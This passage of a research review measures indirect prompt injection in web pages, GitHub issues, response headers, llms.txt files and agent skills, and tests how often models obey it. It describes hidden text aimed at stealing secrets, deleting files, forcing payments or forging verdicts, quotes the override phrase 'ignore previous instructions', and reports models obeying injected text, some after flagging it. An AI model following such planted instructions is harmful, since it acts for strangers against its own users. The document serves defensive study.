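Most of these operators want to keep scrapers away from their own writing, not to target Alice. But some build sites to hijack AI systems. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a scam advertisement for "military" glasses. The page contained 24 attempts to make an automated reviewer approve it. Another site contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a payment account.

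Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. The attackers were again the site operators themselves. Assuming that a site is honest is reasonable if Alice's agent stays on a well-known shop, but the assumption fails when a search result takes the agent to a page like these.

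### What the text asks for

Khodayari and colleagues grouped the instances by meaning, using a program that places similar sentences near each other. Two of the researchers then labelled each group. The figures below are for the combined set, so the host column depends heavily on Censys data.

| Purpose | Instances | Share | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 | 57.8% | 1,864 |
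| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 26.6% | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 20.1% | 245 |
| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 17.1% | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 9.9% | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

The shares add up to 132% because one text can have several purposes. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but this probably overstates the malice. Nearly all of the disruptive text asks for random numbers, nonsense or endless output. One of their examples of copyright protection begins with the same request for random numbers, then declares that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. Whoever wrote that notice seems angry about scraping and not much interested in attacking anyone.

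A more dangerous minority of 157 instances contains commands that can delete files or databases. The 13 attempts to steal data are crude. Nine target the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and four target keys or other secrets. One attempt included an instruction to send the stolen material by email.

Promotional text is more purposeful. It includes 502 demands for positive reviews and 48 attempts to improve a job candidate's chances in automated screening. The clearest commercial motive is to influence what an AI system tells other people about a business or a person.

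Text meant to detect AI use can also change what a web agent does for its user. In 2,499 instances, such text asks any AI system to include a particular word or phrase in its reply. These requests appear in job applications, forums and sign-up forms. If Alice sends her agent to apply for jobs, it may put the requested phrase in her application. The employer may be entitled to check for AI use, but the agent has still followed an instruction from someone other than Alice, and she could lose the job as a result.

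The same few texts recur often. After replacing numbers and other variable parts with placeholders, Khodayari and colleagues sorted the combined set into 363 templates, 54 of which cover 95% of instances. The most common template, a request for random numbers, appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts, while 144 templates appear only once. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that a defence could achieve a lot by recognising the main families.

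That advice deserves some caution, because the 95% describes only the texts that their list of search phrases could catch. They also report that 99% of instances try to replace the model's current task, but much of the list consisted of phrases for doing that. A search for "ignore previous instructions" and similar phrases will naturally find texts that resemble each other. The reuse is still real, since hundreds of hosts have the same request.

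### Can people see it?

By this count, text written to hijack AI systems is seldom visible to people viewing the page. About 70% of the instances in the combined set are in channels that browsers never display, and the other 4,608 are in ordinary page elements. The researchers reloaded those pages in January 2026 and found the text hidden in 2,703 cases and visible in 236. In another 1,583 cases the text was gone, and the remaining 86 were on pages that wouldn't load. Of the instances that could still be checked, 92% were hidden.

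The hidden text was usually nearly the same colour as its background, behind another element, outside the visible area, or in tiny type. Text counted as hidden by colour if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text. A lot of pale grey text falls below that ratio but is still legible, so some of the 2,397 instances counted this way may only have been faint.

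Unit 42 found that 37.8% of the injections in the data its company collects while protecting customers were in plain view, compared with 1.5% of Khodayari and colleagues' combined set. The figures differ partly because Unit 42's list of delivery methods doesn't include headers. Its "visible" category also includes text at the very bottom of a page, where few people look.

The purposes also differ. The most common in Unit 42's data was irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by data destruction (14.2%). Another 6.2% of the injections tried to trigger an unauthorised payment, which isn't a separate category in the larger study. A security company probably encounters more criminal activity on the web than a general crawl does. Unit 42 published only percentages, without the number of pages it examined, so its figures don't show how common these injections are.

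### Do models follow it?

Khodayari and colleagues chose the 100 injections for their summarising trial by removing duplicate prompts, picking one page for each distinct prompt and sampling at random from those pages. They tested each injection in four page formats on 13 models, for a total of 5,200 runs. They then read every answer to see whether the model had followed the injected text and whether it had pointed it out.

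The models obeyed in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate ranged from 3.9% for plain text to 0.2% for raw responses, and also varied with the kind of model.

| Models | Runs | Obeyed | Failed with an error | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, up to 8 billion parameters (3 models) | 1,200 | 4.2% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium, 8 to 70 billion (5) | 2,000 | 0.6% | 14.2% | 20.7% |
| Large, 70 billion or more (3) | 1,200 | 1.2% | 12.0% | 13.8% |
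| Closed, size not public (2) | 800 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 25.1% |

On plain text, small models obeyed the injected instructions 8.0% of the time, and the other classes between 2.4% and 3.4%. Large models obeyed slightly more often than medium ones, but the difference is only 14 successful injections against 12 and may well be chance. In six runs, a model identified the injection and obeyed it anyway, in one case by switching to German.

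Errors affected 25.8% of raw-response runs and 20.3% of HTML runs but only 0.7% of plain-text runs, mostly because pages were too long. These errors can't explain the whole gap between formats, though. About 335 of the 1,300 raw-response runs failed. If they had all worked and the models had obeyed in 8% of them, the rate for small models on plain text, the raw-response rate would be about 2.3%, still well below 3.9%. The researchers' explanation, that markup shows the model which text is hidden, is therefore plausible. It's also possible that models overlook an instruction in a much longer input.

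The 3.9% is an average over distinct prompts, each equally likely to be sampled whether it appeared once or a thousand times. A system that summarised random affected pages would encounter the request for random numbers far more often, so its rate could be higher or lower than 3.9%.

The models in this test also only summarised pages. They had no tools, no accounts and only one turn, so the worst they could do was write a bad summary. Obeying a request for random numbers counts as a success in this test, but the models had no way to carry out a command to delete a database. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* quotes the security company Forcepoint as saying that an AI system that only summarises is low-risk, while one that can send email or make payments is a high-impact target.

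It isn't clear whether a full agent would follow injected instructions more or less often than the models in the trial. Its developer may have trained it to resist them, or may require the user to confirm each payment. But an agent reads many pages during one task, and an early mistake can affect what it does later. Khodayari and colleagues expect differences in both directions. trackr.live also warns that when a product uses a small, cheap model to condense pages for a larger one, the kind of model that followed the instructions most often reads the pages first. The trial didn't test that arrangement.

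### Google's scan

Google also searched Common Crawl and published its findings in the same month. Its researchers first searched for common phrases, such as "if you are an AI". They then used Gemini, Google's language model, to classify the text on the matching pages by its purpose and by whether it looked out of place in the document. People then reviewed the results.

The second step was meant to filter out false alarms from educational material. It makes large scans cheaper, but Khodayari and colleagues note that the language model in such a classifier may itself be hijacked by an injection it reads. Google doesn't report how often Gemini misclassified pages.

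Google sorted what remained into six kinds, and SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes several of the examples. One prank tells assistants to tweet like a bird. Some site owners give helpful guidance on summarising their site, and others want the assistant to call their company the best. Others try to keep AI systems out, and one such site lures them to a page that never finishes loading.

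Google called only the last two kinds malicious. One tries to steal data, for instance by telling the AI system to email credentials to an address, and the other tries to delete the files on the user's machine. Google's researchers judged that many of these attempts were experiments or jokes, and they found few of the advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

This agrees fairly well with the 13 attempts at data theft in the larger study. But Google doesn't say how many injections it found in any category or how many pages it scanned, only that each monthly archive holds two to three billion pages. Its post reports a 32% rise in the malicious category over three months, but without a starting figure, this could mean a handful of extra pages or thousands.

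The two studies also use different definitions. Google treats pranks and helpful guidance as harmless, whereas Khodayari and colleagues count any text that works as an instruction to an AI system. The rate of eight pages per million would be lower under Google's narrower definition, but nobody has published the figures needed to say by how much.

### What a phrase search misses

Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound, which is almost certainly true for explicit written instructions on the pages they searched. A search using their list would miss unfamiliar wording, most text in other languages, words disguised with odd characters or codes, and text inside pictures. Unit 42 also found scripts that assemble the instruction only after the page has loaded, which a search of the stored source may not catch. The archive also wouldn't contain an injection that a site serves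 only to AI agents.

On the other hand, the total could fall if a later check showed that many of the header matches were false positives. Header surveys also don't all use the same standard. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, found headers aimed at AI agents on 7,959 sites but classed only 30 cases as injection attempts. This matters less for Alice's agent, which doesn't receive headers.

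Nobody knows what share of the real total the list finds. If it were one in ten, the true rate would be about 80 pages per million, and if one in a hundred, about 800. In one of Unit 42's cases, the footer of a fake betting site presents the site, in ordinary visible words, as the only official and trustworthy one. A list of phrases like "ignore previous instructions" would probably miss this footer because nothing in it resembles them.

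Several teams found mostly crude attempts, but this is not very reassuring because Google, Khodayari and colleagues, and Forcepoint all searched for much the same phrases. Forcepoint also found more worrying material, including a complete PayPal transaction written for agents that can make payments, though trackr.live notes that there is no evidence of any agent carrying it out.

The texts that a phrase search misses are probably more harmful than the ones it finds. A thief trying to steal card numbers has much more reason to avoid phrases that every filter looks for than someone trying to disrupt a scraper, such as the site owner who wanted one to print the word "cabbage" five million times. The count of 13 attempts at data theft is therefore likely to be a much larger undercount than the count of 8,894 attempts at disruption.

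## Do code repositories, response headers and files written for agents show the same picture?

Khodayari and colleagues could find only wording that resembled the phrases on their list. Another method is to search for text that an AI system receives but people never see, which deserves a closer look whatever its wording. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched for such text on GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code.

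Many projects on GitHub now run AI agents that sort bug reports, review proposed changes or write code. These agents often hold an access token that lets them change the project. They read issues, which are bug reports or requests that anyone with an account can file, and pull requests, in which contributors propose changes.

### Searching for hidden text

Nakibly and Babo collected every public GitHub issue and pull request created between June and September 2026, about 95.1 million items. They took roughly 47.6 million more from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, which let them include comments and go back to August 2025. GH Archive has become patchy, and in August 2026 it held about 2% of the issues in their own collection. They also fetched the README, a project's front-page description, from each of the two million most-starred repositories (a star is GitHub's version of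 a bookmark).

The first attempt searched one month of data for 3,721 phrases. Excluding the output of AI review tools and text written by repository owners left 123 matches, of which 116 were false alarms. Many of these came from discussions of prompt injection, which are common on GitHub.

The chosen method uses HTML comments, which GitHub never displays but most agents receive as part of the raw text. After a filter removed routine markers left by automated tools, 4.9 million (3.4%) of the 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments still contained hidden text. Two language models, one fast and one stronger, reduced these to 13,141 candidates.

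The next step removed candidates copied from templates, a problem peculiar to sites like GitHub. Projects write templates for new issues and pull requests, often with hidden guidance, and GitHub copies the template into every new item. One hidden note to AI agents can therefore turn up hundreds of times, each time appearing to be written by whoever filed the item. Comparing the candidates with the projects' templates eliminated 7,890 of them (60%). Reviewers read the other 5,251 individually and kept 2,281.

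The reviewers' reading made the biggest difference to the count of attacks. The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of these items as attacks, but the reviewers accepted only 32 of them and found 11 more that it had labelled as something else, for a total of 43. Without the reviewers, the published number would have been about 24 times as high. The true number is probably above 43, because nobody read the hidden text that the models had discarded and the search ignored visible injections.

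Counting each item once, about one hidden passage in 2,150 was meant for an AI system, and one in 114,000 was an attack. Most of the rest were notes to human editors, text that someone had disabled without deleting, and markers for ordinary software.

### Who writes to agents on GitHub?

| Purpose | Issues, pull requests and comments | Repositories, by README |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate the project's own agents | 1,519 | 0 |
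| Steer what an agent writes | 374 | 80 |
| Restrict, identify or trap agents | 345 | 23 |
| Attack someone else's agent | 43 | 4 |
| Total | 2,281 | 107 |

Most of this text is routine housekeeping. For example, one agent leaves a hidden note claiming a task so that another doesn't start on it, or a maintainer tells the project's AI reviewer what to include in a report. Project insiders wrote 94% of the coordinating text. Of the 374 steering texts, 43 ask an AI reviewer to write in Japanese. Most of the restrictive texts tell a contributor's agent not to touch the part of a form meant for a person.

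Nakibly and Babo count a text as an attack if it tries to make another party's agent act against that party, regardless of who wrote it. This is a sensible rule for GitHub, where a maintainer's instruction to skip a check is configuration, but would be an attack if a stranger wrote it.

Nineteen of the 43 attacks are attempts to steal secrets such as access tokens, 16 are attempts to use the agent for a side job, and eight are attempts to forge its verdict on an issue. One account posted 11 of the side jobs in its own repositories on a single day, asking any agent that picked up the work to star and follow the account first. Outsiders wrote nearly all the others, generally from established accounts (median age 2.8 years). Some were probably security researchers, since six of the attacks send data to services that researchers often use for testing.

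Only two of the four README attacks are distinct. The other two are duplicates in renamed copies of the same repositories. The project's lead developer added one of the two distinct attacks, an instruction for visiting AI systems to buy a digital token.

To see whether attackers prefer obscure projects, Nakibly and Babo also checked the READMEs of 250,000 repositories created in one week of October 2026. They found no attacks and concluded that attackers don't operate there, but the sample is too small to support that conclusion. At the rate they found in popular repositories, two per million, a sample of this size would contain half an attack on average and none about 60% of the time.

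### Would the attacks have worked?

Nakibly and Babo tested each of the 43 attacks on five models acting as the targeted agent, using mock tools that recorded the actions each model attempted. GPT-5.6-luna, a small and fast model, carried out all or part of eight attacks (19%). The larger GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 carried out none.

That makes eight successes in 215 runs, or 3.7%. This is close to the 3.9% that Khodayari and colleagues measured on plain text, but the resemblance is a coincidence. One of the five models accounts for all eight successes, so the average doesn't describe any of the models. That model's 19% success rate is the more relevant figure for a project that runs a cheap model on every new issue.

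Opus returned no answer in 22 of its 43 runs, so the attack failed but the issue also went unsorted. Each model had only one turn, so attacks that needed several steps never got past the first.

### Thirty sites with hostile headers

Andrews searched 217,097,223 server responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 archive, for headers written for AI systems. She works for Signals Corps, which sells security software for agents and so has a commercial interest in the threat. But the archive is public, so anyone can repeat her counts, and the counts don't make the threat look large.

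She found such headers on 7,959 sites. On 7,271 of these, the header points agents to another resource, usually a guide to the site. Thirty sites sent injection attempts, 22 of them as pranks. Another 1,709 sites had headers that matched her keywords but weren't meant for AI systems, and a detector that looked only at header names would have wrongly flagged 910 of them.

trackr.live puts 51.2% of the instances in Khodayari and colleagues' combined set in headers, which seems hard to square with 30 sites. But one figure is a share of instances and the other is a number of sites, and Khodayari and colleagues accepted header matches without reading them.

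Andrews also tested whether three Claude models would obey instructions in response headers when running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Everyday tasks, such as checking whether a site was up, exposed the models to her test headers, but by default they didn't act on them. When a prompt told the models to do as the site said, they obeyed in seven of nine runs. This suggests that a user can undo much of a model's resistance with one careless sentence, though nine runs are very few.

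### Files written for agents

Most of those headers point to llms.txt, a plain-text file that describes a website for language models. For Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026), the crawler requested the file, and in some cases a longer version, from a large random sample of hosts it had recently reached and from some hosts already known to have an llms.txt file. It collected 584,107 non-empty files. Website-building tools and plug-ins had generated about two thirds of them.

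A phrase search put ten files in the most serious category. Common Crawl's staff read all ten and judged four to be genuine injections. One is an instruction for the model to bark like a dog, another is a request for it to become a catgirl, and a third is a researcher's clearly labelled test. Technical people seem to have written all four to make a point.

The search also found 102 files with promotional instructions, such as always recommending the company's product. Khodayari and colleagues would count those as injections. Including them raises the rate from about 7 to about 181 per million files, so the choice of definition affects the rate far more than any error in the search.

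Signals Corps separately surveyed llms.txt files from 113,457 sites in Common Crawl and found two injection attempts, or about 18 per million sites. The other survey found four, and these counts are too small to show that the two rates differ.

A file can also be dangerous without containing anything hostile. *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install* (Heaton, 2026) describes a scan in which the researcher Alon Hertz found 8,265 llms.txt-type files on the sites of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. In 120 of them (1.5%), the instructions named software packages or domains that nobody had registered. Hertz registered some of the names and published harmless packages that sent a report when installed. The first report came from a Fortune 500 company in under an hour, and dozens followed. Coding agents, including Claude and Codex, had installed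 the packages.

A count of hostile text would have been zero on those 120 sites, because their owners had written ordinary documentation that contained mistakes. The 1.5% measures exposure, which is closer to a structural rate than to a rate of hostile text. It also doesn't show how often agents open such files. Ahrefs' *We Analyzed 137K Sites* found that 97% of the llms.txt files it tracked received no requests in May 2026.

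Agent skills carry more risk than documentation. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that a user installs to teach an agent a new task. OpenClaw reports that people tried to publish skills containing known malware as soon as ClawHub, its agent's public skill registry, opened. Lakera's *The Agent Skill Ecosystem* describes an audit of 4,310 skills. Of these, 44 (1.0%) belonged to one malware campaign, and together they had more than 12,500 downloads. Signals Corps scanned a much larger sample of 81,535 skills in September.

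The 44 are a better guide to the danger than the number of suspicious patterns. Lakera also found command-injection patterns in 43.4% of the skills, but such patterns are often harmless. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) scanned 107 skills, plug-ins and sets of configuration files. They got 276 serious warnings and found no malice behind any of them.

### Which rates can be compared?

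| Channel and source | Unit | Units scanned | Hostile | Per million units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Khodayari and colleagues) | Page | 1.2 billion | 9,676 | 8.1 |
| Web hosts (Khodayari and colleagues) | Host | 24.8 million | 285 | 11.5 |
| GitHub issues, pull requests and comments (Nakibly and Babo) | Item | 142.7 million | 43 | 0.30 |
| GitHub READMEs (Nakibly and Babo) | Repository | 2 million | 4 | 2.0 |
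| Response headers (Andrews) | Site | 217 million responses | 30 | – |
| llms.txt files (Common Crawl) | File | 584,107 | 4 | 6.8 |
| llms.txt files (Signals Corps) | Site | 113,457 | 2 | 18 |
| ClawHub skills (Lakera) | Skill | 4,310 | 44 | 10,200 |

The header row has no rate because one site may send a single response or a hundred thousand, so dividing sites by responses would give a meaningless number. Multiplying the 30 sites by ten to estimate the number in the whole archive would also be wrong, because a large site probably appears in any tenth of it.

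The two llms.txt surveys come closest to measuring the same thing, although one site can have two files. GitHub issues and web pages are also reasonable to compare if the definitions match, because each is a single document that an agent might read. Nakibly and Babo describe their 2,281 findings, 16 per million, as comparable to "roughly 13 per million pages" on the open web, but the rate for pages is 8.1 per million. The 13 comes from dividing Khodayari and colleagues' combined count, which includes results from Censys and Shodan, by the number of addresses from Common Crawl alone.

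The rate of 16 per million is also too high for this purpose, because two thirds of the findings are projects' instructions to their own agents. Excluding those leaves 762 findings, or 5.3 per million, and many of these only configure a team's own reviewer. Under a definition like Khodayari and colleagues', GitHub's rate would therefore be between 0.3 and 5.3 per million, which is lower than the web's. Part of the difference may arise because one search was for phrases and the other for concealment.

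READMEs seem to be attacked more often (2.0 per million) than issues (0.30 per million), but a repository has one README and may have thousands of issues. The figure for skills is even less comparable with the other rows because Lakera counted malware whether or not the skill's text was written to mislead a model.

### Do power and cheap posting attract attackers?

The purposes of the attacks give the best evidence that an agent's power matters. On GitHub, where agents hold access tokens, 142.7 million items contained 19 attempts to steal secrets, or 0.13 per million. Khodayari and colleagues found 13 attempts at data theft in their combined set. Even if all 13 had come from Common Crawl, the rate there would be 0.011 per million pages, about a twelfth of the GitHub rate. The true gap may be smaller, because a phrase search probably undercounts data theft.

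Attackers on GitHub also choose their targets. Twenty-four of the 43 attacks address a particular agent that the project runs, and 19 are in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Google's gemini-cli project received four, the latest in item 28,901. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, so at most 28,901 had been opened by then. That gives at least 138 attacks per million items, about 460 times the average across GitHub.

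Powerful agents may not be the whole reason. These projects are also famous, and several have bug-bounty programs that pay researchers for finding weaknesses.

Easy posting doesn't seem to be enough by itself to attract many attacks. Filing an issue is easy, yet only one item in 3.3 million was an attack. None of the 43 attacks was in a comment, which is just as easy to post, although the archive was incomplete and covered few comments. The hostile share reached 1% on ClawHub, where strangers could post skills that ran with full access to the user's computer. Screening hasn't stopped new malicious skills from arriving there, as Unit 42 found more between February and May 2026.

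Job applications complicate this explanation. Nakibly and Babo cite a study that found hidden injections in about 1% of real résumés, roughly the same as the share of malware among Lakera's skills. Software that ranks applicants can do little else, but applicants know that an AI system may read their résumés, and they stand to gain a job. That knowledge and the direct reward may attract attackers as much as an agent's privileges do.

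None of these studies separates the possible causes. A better test would compare projects of similar popularity with and without an agent that reads new issues. Nakibly and Babo's full collection of issues would allow this comparison, but they haven't published one.

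## How does a count in a collection become a bound on risk?

Villa and Tan found that 0.10% of untrusted elements had something clickable but no cue, and the count by Khodayari and colleagues works out to about eight hostile pages per million. Neither paper gives a margin of error for these figures. Calculating a bound on the risk to users from them requires allowing for chance variation in the sample, pages that resemble each other and labelling mistakes, then adding up a very small risk over a very large number of pages.

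### How much could luck have changed the count?

If Villa and Tan had drawn another set of pages in the same way, they would have found a slightly different number of cases. When cases are rare and independent of each other, the number found follows a Poisson distribution:

P(*k* cases) = e^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!

λ is the average count over many such samples. The exact 95% interval for 94 cases starts at the λ for which 94 or more cases would turn up 2.5% of the time. It ends at the λ for which 94 or fewer would turn up 2.5% of the time.

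| Cases among 90,408 elements | Share | Interval for the count | Interval for the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 (no cue) | 0.104% | 76.0 to 115.0 | 0.084% to 0.127% |
| 15 (no cue, links excluded) | 0.017% | 8.4 to 24.7 | 0.009% to 0.027% |
| 0 (hypothetical) | 0% | 0 to 3.0 | 0% to 0.003% |

The binomial distribution, which takes account of the fixed total of 90,408, gives the same shares to this precision.

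The last row uses the "rule of three". If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding nothing in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is about the highest rate that would still produce a count of zero at least 5% of the time. Medical researchers use the rule when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, and also recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for the effect.

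The rule helps check reports of zero. The search of 250,000 new GitHub repositories found no attacks, but that result is compatible with a rate of up to 12 per million, six times the rate in popular repositories. Prismata's 20 adaptive tests are too few for the rule, but solving the equation exactly gives an upper limit of 14%.

### Elements on one site resemble each other

These intervals are too narrow because they were calculated as if all 90,408 elements were independent. A shop builds its product pages from a template, so if one review box lacks a cue, the review boxes on the shop's other pages probably lack one too.

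This repetition lets Prismata reuse its labels, especially in Mind2Web, where an agent sees nearly the same page at several steps of a task. But an element that repeats an earlier one adds little information to the count.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the average number of elements per site and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike elements from the same site are. ρ is 0 if elements from the same site are no more alike than elements from different sites, and 1 if all the elements within each site are the same. Dividing the number of elements by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent elements that would be equally informative.

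The Mind2Web half supplied 65,416 of the elements. Deng and colleagues collected that dataset from 137 websites, so *m* is at least 65,416 / 137, or about 477.5. With a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is

1 + (477.5 − 1) × 0.1 ≈ 48.6

and the 65,416 elements are worth about 1,345 independent ones.

The Common Crawl half has only 24,992 elements, but they come from 2,832 domains, or about nine per domain. With the same ρ, the design effect is 1.8 and the effective sample is about 14,000 elements, roughly ten times that of the larger half.

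| Assumed ρ | Mind2Web elements are worth | Common Crawl elements are worth | Interval for the no-cue share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65,416 | 24,992 | 0.08% to 0.13% |
| 0.01 | 11,350 | 23,180 | 0.06% to 0.16% |
| 0.05 | 2,640 | 17,960 | 0.03% to 0.24% |
| 0.1 | 1,345 | 14,020 | 0.02% to 0.32% |

The intervals in the last column come from averaging the two design effects, weighted by number of elements, dividing both 94 and 90,408 by that average, and recalculating the Poisson interval. This approximation assumes that each site in a half contributes about the same number of elements. If a few sites contribute most of them, the intervals should be even wider.

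Nobody has published ρ for these pages, though Villa and Tan could calculate it from their data. It may be small, as it often is for rare features. But Villa and Tan's site-by-site chart shows that most sites meet both of Prismata's conditions for nearly all untrusted elements, so the exceptions are probably concentrated on the remaining sites, which would raise ρ.

The hostile count has the same weakness. One template covers 1,463 of the 9,676 pages, on two hosts, and four others cover 548, 540, 458 and 359 pages on a single host each. Another crawl might easily have missed some of these hosts. The interval of 7.9 to 8.2 per million treats the pages as independent, so it is too narrow.

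If hosts rather than pages are independent, the variance of the total page count is roughly the sum of the squared page counts of the individual hosts. The hosts behind those five templates alone give a standard deviation of about 1,400 pages, compared with 98 under the Poisson assumption. The interval then becomes about 6 to 10 per million, and including the remaining hosts would widen it further.

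### Correcting for labelling mistakes

A larger sample reduces sampling error but does not correct for an annotator that makes the same kind of mistake throughout. Epidemiologists have long had this problem with medical tests, and they usually use the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978, to address it. The correction requires the test's sensitivity, which is the share of real cases it detects, and its specificity, which is the share of non-cases it correctly clears.

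The observed rate combines the real cases that the test detects with the false alarms:

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to a rapid HIV test. Of 225 pregnant participants in a survey, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. Correcting for the test's sensitivity of 94.1% and specificity of 96.9% lowers the estimate to 2.4%, less than half the original figure. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the data are also compatible with no infections. Most of this uncertainty arises because the specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

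Villa and Tan don't report either property for the models that annotated their pages. The next table is calculated as if the whole annotation process were a single test that detects 90% of no-cue cases.

| Assumed specificity | Expected false alarms among 90,408 elements | Corrected no-cue share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.116% |
| 99.99% | 9 | 0.104% |
| 99.95% | 45 | 0.060% |
| 99.9% | 90 | 0.004% |
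| 99.8% | 181 | −0.107% |

Even a specificity of 99.9% would produce about 90 false alarms here, and the models reported 94 cases. An observed rate of 0.1% therefore can't be told apart from an annotator's false-positive rate of 0.1%.

In the second row, the correction leaves the rate unchanged because the misses and false alarms happen to cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give this point as (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity). Below it the raw rate is too high, and above it too low. Without the sensitivity and specificity, nobody can tell whether the 0.10% is too high or too low.

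The negative share in the last row is impossible. Either the assumed specificity is too low, or there were unusually few false alarms by chance. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) also reports negative results, from an attempt to correct a language model's verdicts on film recommendations. Specificity was estimated from three hand-labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

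The same problem had more serious consequences in an early coronavirus survey in Santa Clara County, California. According to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*, the survey's revised estimate was that 1.2% of residents had antibodies, with an interval of 0.7% to 1.8%. One reanalysis that allowed for uncertainty about the test widened the interval to between 0% and 2.1%.

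The rule of three also gives the amount of checking needed. To show that fewer than one non-case in 10,000 sets off a false alarm, a person would have to check 30,000 non-cases without finding a false alarm. At about 16 untrusted elements per page, that is nearly 1,900 pages. The expert who annotated WebArena pages for Villa and Tan needed about an hour per page.

False alarms are much easier to deal with, because someone can read the 94 cases. That might take a day or two and would show how many are real. The paper doesn't mention such a check.

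### What if the annotator misses the cases that matter?

Misses are harder to correct for because they could be anywhere among the elements not marked as untrusted. The Mind2Web half contains about 3.2 million elements, of which the annotating model marked 65,416 as untrusted. If it wrongly attributed just 0.1% of the others to the site's developer, it missed about 3,150 untrusted elements. If 3% of those have something clickable beneath them and no cue before it, the count of such cases should be about 188 instead of 94.

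A share of 3% would be high for untrusted elements in general, but the missing ones probably aren't typical. Text inside a box called "review-card" is easy to attribute to a customer, but the same text in an unnamed box may look like the shop's own. An annotating model is therefore most likely to miss untrusted text with no cue, which is the text the study was meant to count.

The ordinary correction assumes one sensitivity for everything. Here is an invented example in which the model finds 95% of most untrusted elements but only 30% of those that are above something clickable and have no cue:

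| Untrusted elements | Found | Share found (invented) | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing clickable beneath | 89,322 | 95% | 94,023 |
| Clickable, with a cue first | 992 | 95% | 1,044 |
| Clickable, with no cue | 94 | 30% | 313 |

Overall, the model finds 94.8% of the untrusted elements. A researcher who measured that rate on a random sample of pages would use it to correct the count of no-cue elements from 94 to 99, but the true number is 313. Using the true number raises the no-cue share from 0.10% to 0.33% overall, and from 8.7% to 23% among elements with something clickable beneath them.

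There is some evidence that language models' misses follow patterns like this. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared a language model's verdicts on a food-ordering agent with a full human review of the conversations. The model did best on faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic, and worst on faults that required the whole conversation to detect, such as confirming an order the customer had described several turns earlier. These ratings are rough and come from one product, so they support the general idea but not any particular number.

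In one batch, the product's automatic check flagged none of 100 conversations, although the reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The check missed them mainly because it ignored the model's quality scores. The correction could not have recovered them, because an observed rate of zero gives a corrected rate of zero or less, whatever the sensitivity.

Prismata's labelling model depends on the same cues as the annotating model. On pages where both fail, the defence is vulnerable and the count doesn't reflect this. People would need to label a sample of pages without the models' help to find these cases, and the sample should include many pages from forums and marketplaces, where unmarked text from strangers is most likely.

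### From pages to people

Even an accurate rate per page doesn't describe what happens to someone whose agent reads pages all day. If each page carries an independent risk *p*, the chance of at least one bad event in *n* pages is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

When *n* × *p* is small, this is very nearly *n* × *p*.

Suppose a web agent reads 1,000 pages a week, and on average eight in a million of the pages it reads are hostile. If its model follows the hostile text 0.6% of the time, the rate Khodayari and colleagues found for closed models, the chance of following an injection is 0.000008 × 0.006 per page, or about one in 21 million.

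| In one week | One user | Ten million users |
|---|---|---|
| Pages read | 1,000 | 10 billion |
| Hostile pages read, on average | 0.008 | 80,000 |
| Chance of reading at least one | 0.8% | Practically certain |
| Injections followed, on average | 0.000048 | 480 |
| Chance of following at least one | 1 in 21,000 | Practically certain |

Over a year, there is about a 34% chance that one user's agent reads at least one hostile page, but only about a 1 in 400 chance that it follows the instructions on one. Most people would readily accept that risk. A company running the agent for ten million users, however, would have about 25,000 such cases a year. Even with only 14,400 users, it would have an even chance of at least one case in any given week.

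These numbers depend on several assumptions, and some are probably wrong.

| Assumption | Reason for doubt | Effect on the 480 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents visit pages as if picking them at random from the crawl | People send agents to particular sites for particular tasks | Could be many times lower or higher |
| The phrase search found all the hostile text | It misses unfamiliar wording, other languages and images | Higher |
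| The agent receives all the hostile text | About 45% of the instances are in response headers, which browser agents don't receive | Lower, at about 265 if the number of hostile pages falls by the same share |
| The model follows 0.6% of hostile text | This rests on 5 of 800 runs, with an interval of 0.2% to 1.5% | About 160 to 1,200 from luck alone |
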